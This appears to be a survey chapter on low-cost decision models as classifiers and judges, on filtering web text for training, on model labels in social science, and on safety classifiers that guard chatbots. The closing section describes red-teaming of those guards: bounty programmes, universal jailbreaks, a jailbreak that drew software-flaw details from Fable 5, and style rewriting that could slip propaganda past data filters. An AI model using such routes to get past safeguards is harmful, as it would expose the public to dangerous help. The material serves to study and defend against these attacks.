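| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Answered "none" when one was right | Cost per 1,000 questions |
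|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% | $0.035 |
| Liquid AI's d1-ultra | 41.0% | 9.5% | $0.021 |
| Perplexity's Decider | 56.5% | 1.8% | $0.012 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 60.8% | 9.5% | $0.058 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (writes text) | 37.8% | 4.2% | $0.659 |
| GPT-4o-mini (writes text) | 85.6% | 2.1% | $0.084 |

Jev made the fewest wrong picks largely because it often answered "none". If picking any holding counts as accepting a passage, Youden's J measures how well a model distinguishes passages with a right holding from those without one. J is about 0.44 (0.738 − 0.301) for Jev and 0.58 for Gemini, which cost about 19 times as much.

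Zhong, Li and Lai (2026), in *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, found a much worse failure in simple arithmetic. Jev chose the right answer in 99% of cases when it was on the list, but chose "None" in only 7% of cases when it was missing. For example, when asked for 674 + 27 − 60, which is 641, Jev picked 639 from a list of 642, 639 and 644.

Jev could do the arithmetic. When Zhong and colleagues asked a separate yes/no question about each of the three candidates, Jev correctly rejected them all in 99% of cases. It also always correctly chose "None" when the record already contained the result of the calculation. The probability of "None" usually rose when the right answer was missing from the list, but a wrong number still had a higher probability. A developer can therefore set a threshold for "None" and reject the whole list whenever its probability passes that threshold, even if a number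 has a higher probability. With a threshold chosen on separate problems, Jev rejected 79% of the lists without a right answer and answered 97% of the others correctly.

### Decisions that take several steps

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Can't Jev Decide?*, tested what Jev cannot do because it answers in a single pass. Jev found a single fact without error in records of up to 20,000 tokens and among up to 64 options. The researchers then gave it a log of people joining and leaving projects and asked which projects one person belonged to at the end. After 16 changes, Jev was right only 53% to 80% of the time, depending on the log's length, although it correctly answered every question about what happened on a particular day. It made no mistakes when the log contained only that person's entries, so other people's similar entries must have interfered.

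This weakness comes more from answering in a single pass than from having to choose from a fixed list. On logs of up to 8,000 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B correctly answered 77% of the questions involving two or more changes when it answered in one pass, and 96% when it reasoned in writing first. The answer options were the same in both cases.

The same weakness appeared in 738 real decision tasks, such as applying a company policy to a case. Jev was right on 97.5% of the tasks that Qwen could solve in one pass but only 74% of those for which Qwen needed written reasoning.

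A model that only chooses from lists can still act if software carries out each choice. Deußer and colleagues had Jev pick the next move in text-based simulations of household tasks, with 15 to 44 legal moves at each step. Jev completed 35% of the tasks, compared with 54.5% for Qwen in one pass. It often repeated moves that had achieved nothing.

### Testing the probabilities

TypeSafe describes Jev's probabilities as calibrated. Deußer and colleagues measured a calibration error of only 0.028 over 279,925 Choice answers from 22 datasets, but three large datasets dominate that figure. When each dataset counted equally, the error was 0.061. On one dataset, of messages labelled by emotion, it reached 0.279. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets.

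Jev did worse when one request contained many yes/no questions whose answer was usually "no". It gave "yes" an average probability of 0.209, but "yes" was correct only 4.1% of the time. Because Jev answers each question separately, it cannot use the fact that a message rarely expresses more than one or two of 28 emotions. Developers with labelled examples can correct for this. On a set of unfair clauses in terms of service, choosing thresholds on 1,000 examples raised Jev's F1, which combines precision with the true positive rate, from 0.50 to 0.75.

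Jev's training gave it no clear advantage in calibration over an ordinary open model. Its average calibration error over 33 datasets was 0.074, compared with 0.075 for Qwen. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) reports that an open model's output probabilities were better calibrated than Jev's.

The accuracy of the probabilities also depends on the type of question. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) compares Jev's answers with known probabilities. The yes/no answers were fairly close, but Choice answers tended towards very high probabilities whenever the true probability was one half or more.

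An option's probability also depends on the other options listed. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found that every added option shifted the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival. The 0.97 for "billing" in the support ticket therefore applies only to that list of four teams, and adding a fifth could change it even if that team had nothing to do with payouts. Asking a yes/no question about each option removed this effect but lowered accuracy by about nine points. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports that reordering the options made Jev lose 22% to 24% of its initially correct answers on questions with fewer than eight options, and about 29% on longer lists.

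Even imperfect probabilities can help a developer decide which answers to trust. Jev sorted bank customers' questions into 77 categories with 79.7% accuracy. On the half of the questions where it was most confident, it was right 96.3% of the time.

### Decision models against language model judges

Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether Jev and the Decider could replace the judges that developers already use. They took 5,003 pairs, each a text and one criterion for grading it, from seven public benchmarks with human grades. They grouped the pairs into nine panels, which included chemistry answers, medical advice from chatbots, learners' essays and dialogue. Two panels mostly used yes/no grades for whether a text met a criterion, and the other seven mostly used scales.

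Three fast, low-priced language models served as judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They received the same criteria as the decision models. Each language model ran once with every criterion in a separate request and once with the whole rubric in one request, as the decision models received it. With three judges and nine panels, each decision model had 27 comparisons in each set-up.

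| Result for the decision model | Jev, separate criteria | Jev, whole rubric | Decider, separate criteria | Decider, whole rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly more accurate | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Significantly less accurate | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Within five points | 8 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Inconclusive | 11 | 11 | 9 | 8 |

The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models and took 5 to 350 times as long. Jev graded all nine panels for about six cents in 29 seconds. Gemini, with separate criteria, cost about $20 and took 16 minutes.

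Many of the comparisons were inconclusive, so there could still be real differences in either direction. On some panels, the judges were also so inaccurate that matching them means little. Jev assigned the right level to 13.4% of the learners' essays and the three judges to 14% to 30%, while a human rater matched the average of the other raters on 51.4%. On HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot replies, a fixed guess that ignored the text was right 60.0% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the three judges. The Decider reached 63.1%, but its training data included human ratings from HelpSteer2.

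### Wrong in the same places

Jev answers in one pass, while the three judges reason first. To test whether they make different mistakes, Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven panels with scales, 84 in all. The judges gave 252 verdicts on these pairs, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer.

If the errors had been independent, the share would have been 50.3%. That baseline is high because most of the judges graded more strictly than people did. Suppose the human raters gave an essay a 4 for grammar and Jev gave it a 3. A judge that gives a 3 to half of the other essays that people rated 4 has a 50% chance of repeating Jev's error through strictness alone. The difference between 50.3% and 96.0% therefore means that the judges and Jev went wrong on the same texts more often than their shared strictness would explain.

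Rao and Callison-Burch could not determine the cause. The models may have learned similar habits from similar training data, or the raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Some of the errors may not be errors, since 62 of the 72 from panels with several raters were on pairs where the raters disagreed. Similarly, 86.5% of verdicts repeated the Decider's confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

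### Why cascades save money but add little accuracy

A developer can combine the two kinds of model in a cascade. The decision model answers every question first, the software keeps the answers with high confidence, and a more expensive judge decides the rest. The cascade can be more accurate than the judge alone only if the decision model's kept answers include some that the judge would have got wrong and the decision model got right.

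Suppose a cascade handles 1,000 pairs, keeping the decision model's answer on 600 and sending the other 400 to the judge. On 560 of the 600, both models would be right or both wrong. On 25, only the decision model is right, and on the remaining 15, only the judge would have been right. Compared with sending every pair to the judge, the cascade gets ten more answers right, a gain of one percentage point, and makes 600 fewer calls to the judge.

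Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev and the judges were mostly wrong on the same pairs, so there were few answers that only Jev got right. No cascade that started with Jev beat the best single model by more than 2.7 points, even when they chose the confidence threshold with hindsight. In the runs with separate criteria, they also set thresholds on half of the texts and tested them on the other half. There, the cascades did worse than the best single model on six of nine panels, by up to 7.3 points. Cascades that started with the Decider gained at most 1.7 points, largely because the Decider was already the best single model on most panels. Using more expensive judges as the second stage did not help much either.

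The savings were larger. When the judges read each criterion separately, a cascade that started with Jev matched the best language model judge at less than half its cost on seven panels, and one that started with the Decider did so on six. When the judges read whole rubrics, which is cheaper, each cascade did so on four panels.

A second model can be more useful if a person settles the disagreements. In Demir's legal test, Gemini alone cited a wrong holding in 18.4% of passages. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if the Decider agreed, wrong citations fell to 9.4%, while correct answers fell only from 78.5% to 78.0%. But the share of passages a lawyer would have to look up unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The extra work may be worthwhile in law, where a wrong citation can bring a court sanction.

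Cascades also depend on the decision model being less confident when it is wrong, but this fails if the error is already in the record. Yang, Li and colleagues added to their project logs a one-line summary that left out the latest change. When the outdated answer was among the options, Jev chose it in 61% to 100% of cases, even though the log contradicted it. Its confidence then barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in only 53% of pairs, compared with 83% without the summary. Yang, Li and colleagues also gave Jev the option to hand the question to a stronger model. On the real decision tasks, Jev took that option 1.6% of the time, and for only 3 of its 40 errors.

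## Labelling and filtering text in bulk

Inexpensive verdicts are most useful in large numbers. Billions of labels on web pages can determine what a language model learns from, and thousands of labels on speeches can turn the collection into data for a study.

### How a sample of scores filters the web

Developers train language models mainly on text from the web, much of which is advertising, menus or gibberish. There are far too many pages for people to read, and using a language model to read them is expensive. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of web pages, with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million.

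Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they made that collection without such a bill. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large open model from Meta, scored 460,000 randomly chosen pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The researchers prompted it to add up points for separate criteria and to focus on school-level knowledge, so that it would not favour highly technical pages. They then trained a small classifier on 410,000 of these scores and tested it on the other 50,000. With a pass mark of 3, its F1 against Llama's decisions was 0.82. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, the larger collection they started from, took the classifier 6,000 GPU hours. They kept the pages that scored at least 3, which came to 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

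In a test of the result, two small models differed only in their training data. The model trained on the filtered text scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 33% for the other, and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 46%. The pass mark of 3 was a compromise, because different pass marks suited different benchmarks.

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to filter web pages, without using scores from a large model. Half of its roughly 400,000 training documents were examples of good text, taken from answers to instructions and popular posts on a Reddit forum that explains things in simple terms. The other half were random web pages. They kept the 10% of pages that most resembled the good examples, which raised a small model's average over 22 tasks from 27.5 to 30.2, on a scale where guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 100. Asking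 a language model whether each page was helpful gave 28.6. The choice of good examples mattered even more. For a larger model, using Wikipedia instead lowered the average from 41.0 to 35.7.

In both projects, the researchers judged the filter by the model trained on the text it selected. Li and colleagues found that people's opinions of individual pages were of limited use for finding good training text. Developers can therefore check the filter's verdicts by their consequences, as Armstrong's donor does with the two funded teams, without deciding whether any particular page is good.

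### From one cut-off to many tiers

Newer filters rank pages more finely and discard less. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model, sorted web pages into 24 topics and split each topic into 20 tiers by quality score, so a travel page is ranked only against other travel pages. The developers could choose separately how much to use from each of the resulting 480 groups. They also repeated some of the best text during training.

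Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach. A strong language model gave yes/no verdicts on several hundred thousand pages, and a small classifier learned to predict them. On a small set of pages that the company hand-picked for difficulty, this classifier ranked a good page above a bad one 91% of the time. The DataComp-LM classifier did so 65% of the time and the FineWeb-Edu classifier 52%, hardly better than chance.

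The company also trained models on text ranked by each classifier. With the DataComp-LM classifier, a model would have needed 1.35 times as much computing to predict general web text equally well. Verdicts alone saved a lot of computing, though people had written the pages and simple rules had already removed most of the English ones.

Reflection AI kept 45% of the remaining English web text and repeated the best of it up to about twice. Keeping the top 15% worked best in its smallest tests, but keeping the top 30% worked best in its largest. A large model needs so much text that, with a strict filter, its training has to repeat the same pages. The strict cut-offs of 2024, which researchers chose by testing fairly small models, may therefore remove too much text for large ones.

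A single score also cannot serve every purpose. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, point out that a legal analysis may contain careful reasoning but score poorly as teaching material. Their small models give each document 18 labels, covering properties such as reasoning depth, commercial bias and the presence of personal data. Seventeen are ratings or choices, and the other is a one-sentence description. The team used 3,936 GPUs to label about 500 million documents in three and a half hours. Their largest model scored 0.779 out of 1 for agreement with Gemini 3 Pro, but the team did not measure agreement with people.

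### What a filter throws away

A filter for training text can reject many good pages without much harm, because the web has plenty more. *LittleLearner* uses a deliberately strict filter to train a model limited to what children learn up to the age of about 11. On two test collections, the filter kept only 35% to 42% of the suitable documents but almost none of the unsuitable ones. The losses do more harm when they fall mainly on one subject or style.

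The FineWeb-Edu filter favoured pages about education, history and culture over those about business, law, entertainment and travel. The model trained on the pages it selected was better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers but worse on Reddit posts and general web text. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), which proposes a rival method, suggests that a classifier like DataComp-LM's may rate news articles as poor text because they are not written as questions and answers.

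Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much style alone affects the FineWeb-Edu classifier's scores. They asked a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6% to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas. The rewriting may have changed some of the content. Even so, someone could use the same method to get propaganda into training data.

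Part of the problem comes from the large model that supplied the scores. Three students rated each of 100 pages by the same criteria as Llama, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that a filter trained on good examples doesn't simply select similar pages. An ideal classifier that separates a reference set from ordinary web pages gives a page x the score

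s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref(x) and p_web(x) are how common such pages are in the reference set and on the web. Suppose recipes make up 10% of both, while physics problems make up 1% of the reference set and 0.01% of the web. A recipe scores 0.5 and a physics problem 0.99, although the reference set contains ten times as many recipes. The filter prefers whatever is rare on the web.

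This preference often helps, because most of what is common on the web is poor. In their experiments, stricter filtering usually raised a model's benchmark scores but often made it worse at predicting the reference set as a whole. Training on the filtered web pages sometimes gave better benchmark scores than training on the reference set. The researchers conclude that these scores measure something closer to style or subject than to quality.

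### When labels become research data

Social scientists use verdicts to turn text into numbers. To find out whether conservative politicians talk about the economy more than progressive ones, a researcher needs a label for every speech. Trained students or experts used to provide these labels. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, cite several studies in which language models matched or outperformed human labellers on some tasks. They also reviewed 93 papers on using language models as labellers and found that 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions, but 48 of those 85 did not address checking the model's labels.

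A model can label text with high accuracy and still lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose progressives and conservatives each gave 1,000 speeches, of which 200 were about the economy. A model labels every progressive speech correctly but wrongly labels 40 other conservative speeches as economic. It is right on 98% of all the speeches, yet it puts the economic share at 24% for conservatives and 20% for progressives. This difference would be statistically significant in a standard test (p ≈ 0.03), although the true shares are equal.

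Baumann and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science that already had human labels, and had 18 language models label the texts using several versions of each prompt. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared each conclusion with the one from the human labels.

Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, giving equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect. Conclusions drawn at random would have been wrong about 62% of the time. GPT-4o found an effect in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the labels did show one, it missed the effect in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%. The risk varied by task, from 5% for recognising humour to over 65% for classifying political ideology with some models.

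Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If a result is just below the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05 with human labels but just above it with a model's labels, the study counts this as a wrong conclusion. Near the threshold, the error rate approached 70%. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones would probably do better. But closeness to the threshold cannot explain the reversed effects, or why GPT-4o's estimates of effect size were off by 41% on average even when it correctly detected an effect.

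By choosing among the 18 models and a handful of prompts, a dishonest researcher could produce a false effect for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed, and hide 98% of the real effects. With only the seven best models, the figures were still 70% and 68%. Yet prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the variation in risk that Baumann and colleagues could explain. These findings can both be true if rewording a prompt rarely makes the labels better or worse overall but changes which texts the model gets wrong. They recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

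### Removing the bias with a random sample

Researchers can use prediction-powered inference to correct estimates based on a model's labels, just as they can use it to correct a judge's pass rate. Suppose a model labels 30% of 100,000 speeches as economic. People then label 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and find that 22% are economic, while the model labelled 31% of the same 1,000 as economic. The model's figure is nine percentage points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the speeches is 30 − 9 = 21%.

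*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains why this removes the bias. The model's average on a random sample and its average on the whole collection estimate the same number, so the model's bias cancels out when the researcher subtracts one from the other. The researcher does not need to know what kind of mistakes the model makes, but the sample must be random. If people label only the speeches that look easy, the bias will not cancel.

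The correction adds little precision if the model often disagrees with people. If they disagree on 15% of the sample in this example, adding the model's 100,000 labels to the 1,000 human labels reduces the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) only from 1.3 to about 1.2 percentage points. If they disagree on only 4%, it falls to about 0.6.

Baumann and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested 21 ways of using human labels. With 100 human labels and no model, researchers would have found false effects about 10% of the time. Adding the model's labels without a correction raised that rate to 30–40%. Corrections for regression studies brought false effects down to the intended rate, but the share of real effects missed rose by as much as 60 percentage points. A corrected estimate is uncertain when it rests on few human labels, so a small effect can easily go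 undetected.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts label 5% to 10% of a collection. This is only a rough guide, because precision depends mostly on the number of labels, and 5% of 100,000 texts is 5,000 labels while 5% of 1,000 is only 50. Researchers should also decide beforehand when to stop labelling. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) notes that the usual statistical guarantees generally fail if people stop as soon as they like the result, and develops a method that allows them to do so. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), keeping the model's probabilities instead of only its top label can also affect precision. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists free software for several of these corrections.

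A corrected average doesn't help someone who needs to find particular texts. Researchers who review the evidence on a medical treatment first screen thousands of abstracts to decide which studies to read in full. Suppose 200 of 10,000 abstracts are relevant, and a model with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10 screens them. It selects 190 relevant abstracts and 980 irrelevant ones, so the reviewers read 1,170 abstracts instead of 10,000. But ten relevant abstracts are among the 8,830 it rejected. If the reviewers check 500 of those at random, they will probably find none of the ten. With a large enough sample, they could estimate how many relevant studies the model missed, but they still wouldn't have the ones outside the sample.

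### How much AI use consists of verdicts

It is hard to tell from public data what share of language model use is classification, extraction, ranking or grading. *State of AI* (2026) analyses more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. It divides use into categories such as programming, roleplay and translation, which describe the subject of a request rather than the form of the answer. A request to write a program and a yes/no question about whether a program works could both count as programming, so the study doesn't show this share even for OpenRouter's customers.

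Those customers also don't represent everyone. Aubakirova and Midha (2025), in a post also titled *State of AI*, report that OpenRouter handled more than 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, while OpenAI's programming interface alone averaged about 8.6 trillion. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a blog post from the software company Mozilla.ai, notes that OpenRouter's data leave out models that companies run on their own machines. The small classifiers that filter training data usually run that way.

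Measuring use in tokens also makes verdicts look rarer than they are. According to Empirical Economics of AI, a site that summarises research, programming requests on OpenRouter averaged more than 20,000 tokens of input. Labelling a support ticket with one word might take only 200. If a company labelled 100 such tickets for every programming request, verdicts would make up 99% of its calls but only about half of its tokens.

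Penedo and colleagues needed only 460,000 verdicts from a large model to build a filter for 15 trillion tokens. Idahl and colleagues made about a thousand times as many calls to their own model in one afternoon, but neither count measures the value of the outputs.

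## Classifiers that guard deployed models

When a company uses a classifier to filter a chatbot's messages, each error affects a particular person. A false positive blocks a harmless answer, and a false negative may let a dangerous answer reach someone who will use it. The company can't fix these errors the way a researcher can correct the average of many labels when some of them are wrong. Guard classifiers also have to run while the user waits, and some users are trying to get past them.

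### A check on each side of the answer

The software around a guarded chatbot first sends the user's request to an input classifier, which scores how likely the request is to seek harmful help. If the score passes a threshold, the software refuses the request. Otherwise the chatbot starts to write, and after every token an output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The software stops the answer if this estimate passes a second threshold. Some companies send flagged requests to a weaker model or a human reviewer instead of refusing them.

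A classifier that stops an answer partway through helps only if it does so early enough. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), using 10,000 answers that attacks had drawn from a model. Their classifiers blocked 96.7% of the attacks, but in 117 of the blocked cases the output classifier fired only after the user would have seen something harmful.

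The surrounding software can also fail, even when the classifier is right. In one of the team's tests, a fault let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

### From a written policy to a classifier

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get round a model's safeguards. Sharma and colleagues worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. A person without expertise would need many detailed and reliable answers to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that works only once would help them much less.

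The researchers start with a constitution, which lists in plain language what the classifier should block and, separately, what it should allow. The constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of household products and school chemistry. A version of Claude without safety training writes requests and answers for every item on both lists. Other programs translate and rephrase these examples and combine them with known jailbreaks. The researchers then add ordinary harmless messages and train language models to tell the harmful examples from the rest. To cover a new danger, they edit the lists and repeat the process.

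Including a list of permitted topics alongside the forbidden ones improved the classifiers' ability to catch attacks by more than 40%. A classifier that confuses cooking with weapons chemistry would need a high threshold to avoid flagging harmless conversations, and would then miss more attacks. The researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives on several sets of conversations below fixed limits.

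### Tests by people and by machine

Sharma and colleagues first invited 405 people to break a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. The researchers told participants how the system worked and offered rewards of up to $15,000. Participants had to find a jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get past the classifiers and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and none contained more than five answers in full detail. A language model graded the answers against rubrics, and the most successful participants mostly exploited weaknesses in that grading instead of getting past the classifiers.

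The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, too much for a commercial product. The researchers therefore trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of permitted topics, this time for chemical weapons only, and tested them on automatically generated attacks, including kinds left out of training. The classifiers reduced the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the computation needed to produce an answer by 23.7%.

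The 3,000 hours of human effort therefore tested a system too strict to use, while the figures for the practical version come from automated attacks. People who invent new attacks are a harder test. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

### Ordinary and expert chemistry

The small rise in refusals is an average over all conversations, few of which concern chemistry. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder questions for specialists. In a sample of real users' chemistry conversations, Claude itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

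Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers lacked the knowledge to tell advanced but harmless chemistry from dangerous chemistry. Their evidence is that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors when all were set to catch the same share of attacks. That share was only 20%, however, so the trend may differ at the settings a company would use. A small classifier therefore causes the most trouble for experts, who may also gain the most from a capable model.

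### A million requests

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests. The table shows the results for a million requests at two false positive rates.

| | FPR 0.5% | FPR 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless requests flagged | about 5,000 | about 500 |
| Precision | 1.9% | 16% |

At the higher rate, a reviewer would read about 54 flagged requests for each harmful one. Cutting false positives tenfold would still leave five false alarms for every true one, because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones. For half the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.01%.

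A company can get closer to such rates by checking in stages. Suppose a first classifier that uses little compute flags 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. It passes on 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. A better classifier that uses more compute then flags 96% of those harmful requests and 1% of those harmless ones, which again gives 95 true alarms and 500 false ones. The first classifier's false positives use some extra compute but do not bother users. The second classifier runs on only 5% of requests, but these look the most suspicious, so clearing 99% of the harmless ones is harder than it would be for ordinary traffic. It also can't catch harmful requests that the first classifier missed, so developers set the first threshold low.

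*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's models, traces the practice of running classifiers in stages to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a fast test rejected most of the picture and slower tests checked the unclear parts. OpenAI's biology filter has two stages, and the first only checks whether a message is about biology.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt its system. The researchers first replaced the separate checks on requests and answers with an exchange classifier, which reads both together, because some answers look harmless when read without the request. The new classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair.

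They then added a first stage that used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. Together, the two stages used 1/3 + 0.10, or about 43%, of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage made up 77% of that, so any large further saving had to come from reducing the first stage's compute.

They found one in the chatbot's own activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. A linear probe turns these into a probability of harm:

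p = σ(W·ψ + b),

where ψ is the list of activations, W and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. In an example with open models from Google, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The researchers average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word does not stop an answer.

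In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the software combines their scores. Together they caught more attacks than either did alone. Their scores agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. Kohli's panel of nine judges mostly lacked this advantage.

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four systems in turn. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

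| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is the clearest gain. Anthropic says the final system uses about 1% as much computing as running Claude Opus 4. The gain in security is less certain because the tests found few vulnerabilities, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. At the old system's rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on the final system, and they found one. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but experts outside the bounty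 programme found some for the earlier two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate as 87% lower than the original 0.38%. But the old system, rebuilt for this comparison, refused only 0.073% of requests, so the new design accounts for only a small part of that drop. The final system also refused slightly more than the two before it. These figures come from unlabelled live traffic, so they include any justified refusals. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of the final system's refusals would be justified.

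Attacks that get past a guard can also make the model's answers less accurate. Two kinds of attack that worked against the old system lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA from 74%, one to 49% and the other to 32%. An attacker may therefore get a wrong answer, although Cunningham and colleagues expect people to find attacks that reduce accuracy less.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

The refusal rate depends on how much risk a company will accept as well as on the quality of its classifier. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. With this margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the threshold reaches only material that is unlikely to do harm.

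Anthropic has published the policy for computer security, which sorts requests into four groups:

| Group | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding software flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large share as a margin |
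| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws | Allow |

"Dual use" means attackers and defenders need the same help. A classifier whose only input is the conversation often cannot determine who is asking or whether they have permission, so interpreting the text more accurately would not remove every error.

The margin for biology was wider still. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, so that people could use it for other subjects while the company kept working on the classifier. Legitimate research can look dangerous. For example, scientists developing the blood pressure drug captopril isolated toxic parts of snake venom. Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts to comment on it, generated new training examples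 and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests diverted from the model by about 85%. That figure doesn't measure whether the classifier now misses dangerous requests more often, but Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally fires on them. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

Fable 5 hands most flagged requests to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing them. A false positive then gives the user a somewhat worse answer rather than none, which makes a wide margin more tolerable. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, Anthropic's early figure was that fewer than 5% of sessions included a handover. That figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% of requests above, because one session can contain many requests and the newer classifiers cover more subjects.

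One reported jailbreak shows how a fix can move errors from one group of users to another. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. By September, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the safeguards produced fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch but still fired more often than those of Claude Opus 5. Vetted users can get Mythos 5.1, a version with looser safeguards, so for them Anthropic relies partly on who is asking and not only on the text.

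### When the requests change

A classifier that worked well at launch can become less accurate as users bring new topics, wordings or attacks. The number of blocked requests may not reveal this, because harmful requests that the classifier misses look like ordinary allowed traffic. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) notes that a fall in accuracy from 95% to 80% produces no error message. To discover the drop, someone has to label recent traffic, which may take days or weeks.

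Leong tested a warning system that needs no labels. It compares the classifier's latest 100 scores with 100 scores from the start and measures

D = max over x of |F_now(x) − F_start(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 90% of the early scores were below 0.2 but only 60% of recent ones are, D is at least 0.3. A large D triggers an alarm. In 800 runs with four classifiers and five types of change, the system correctly detected 86.8% of changes, after about 40 requests on average.

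These changes were easy to see because mostly harmful requests replaced harmless ones. The test measured whether the scores had changed, not whether the classifier had become less accurate. On more varied traffic, false alarms rose 5.4-fold unless Leong first recalibrated the system on similar traffic.

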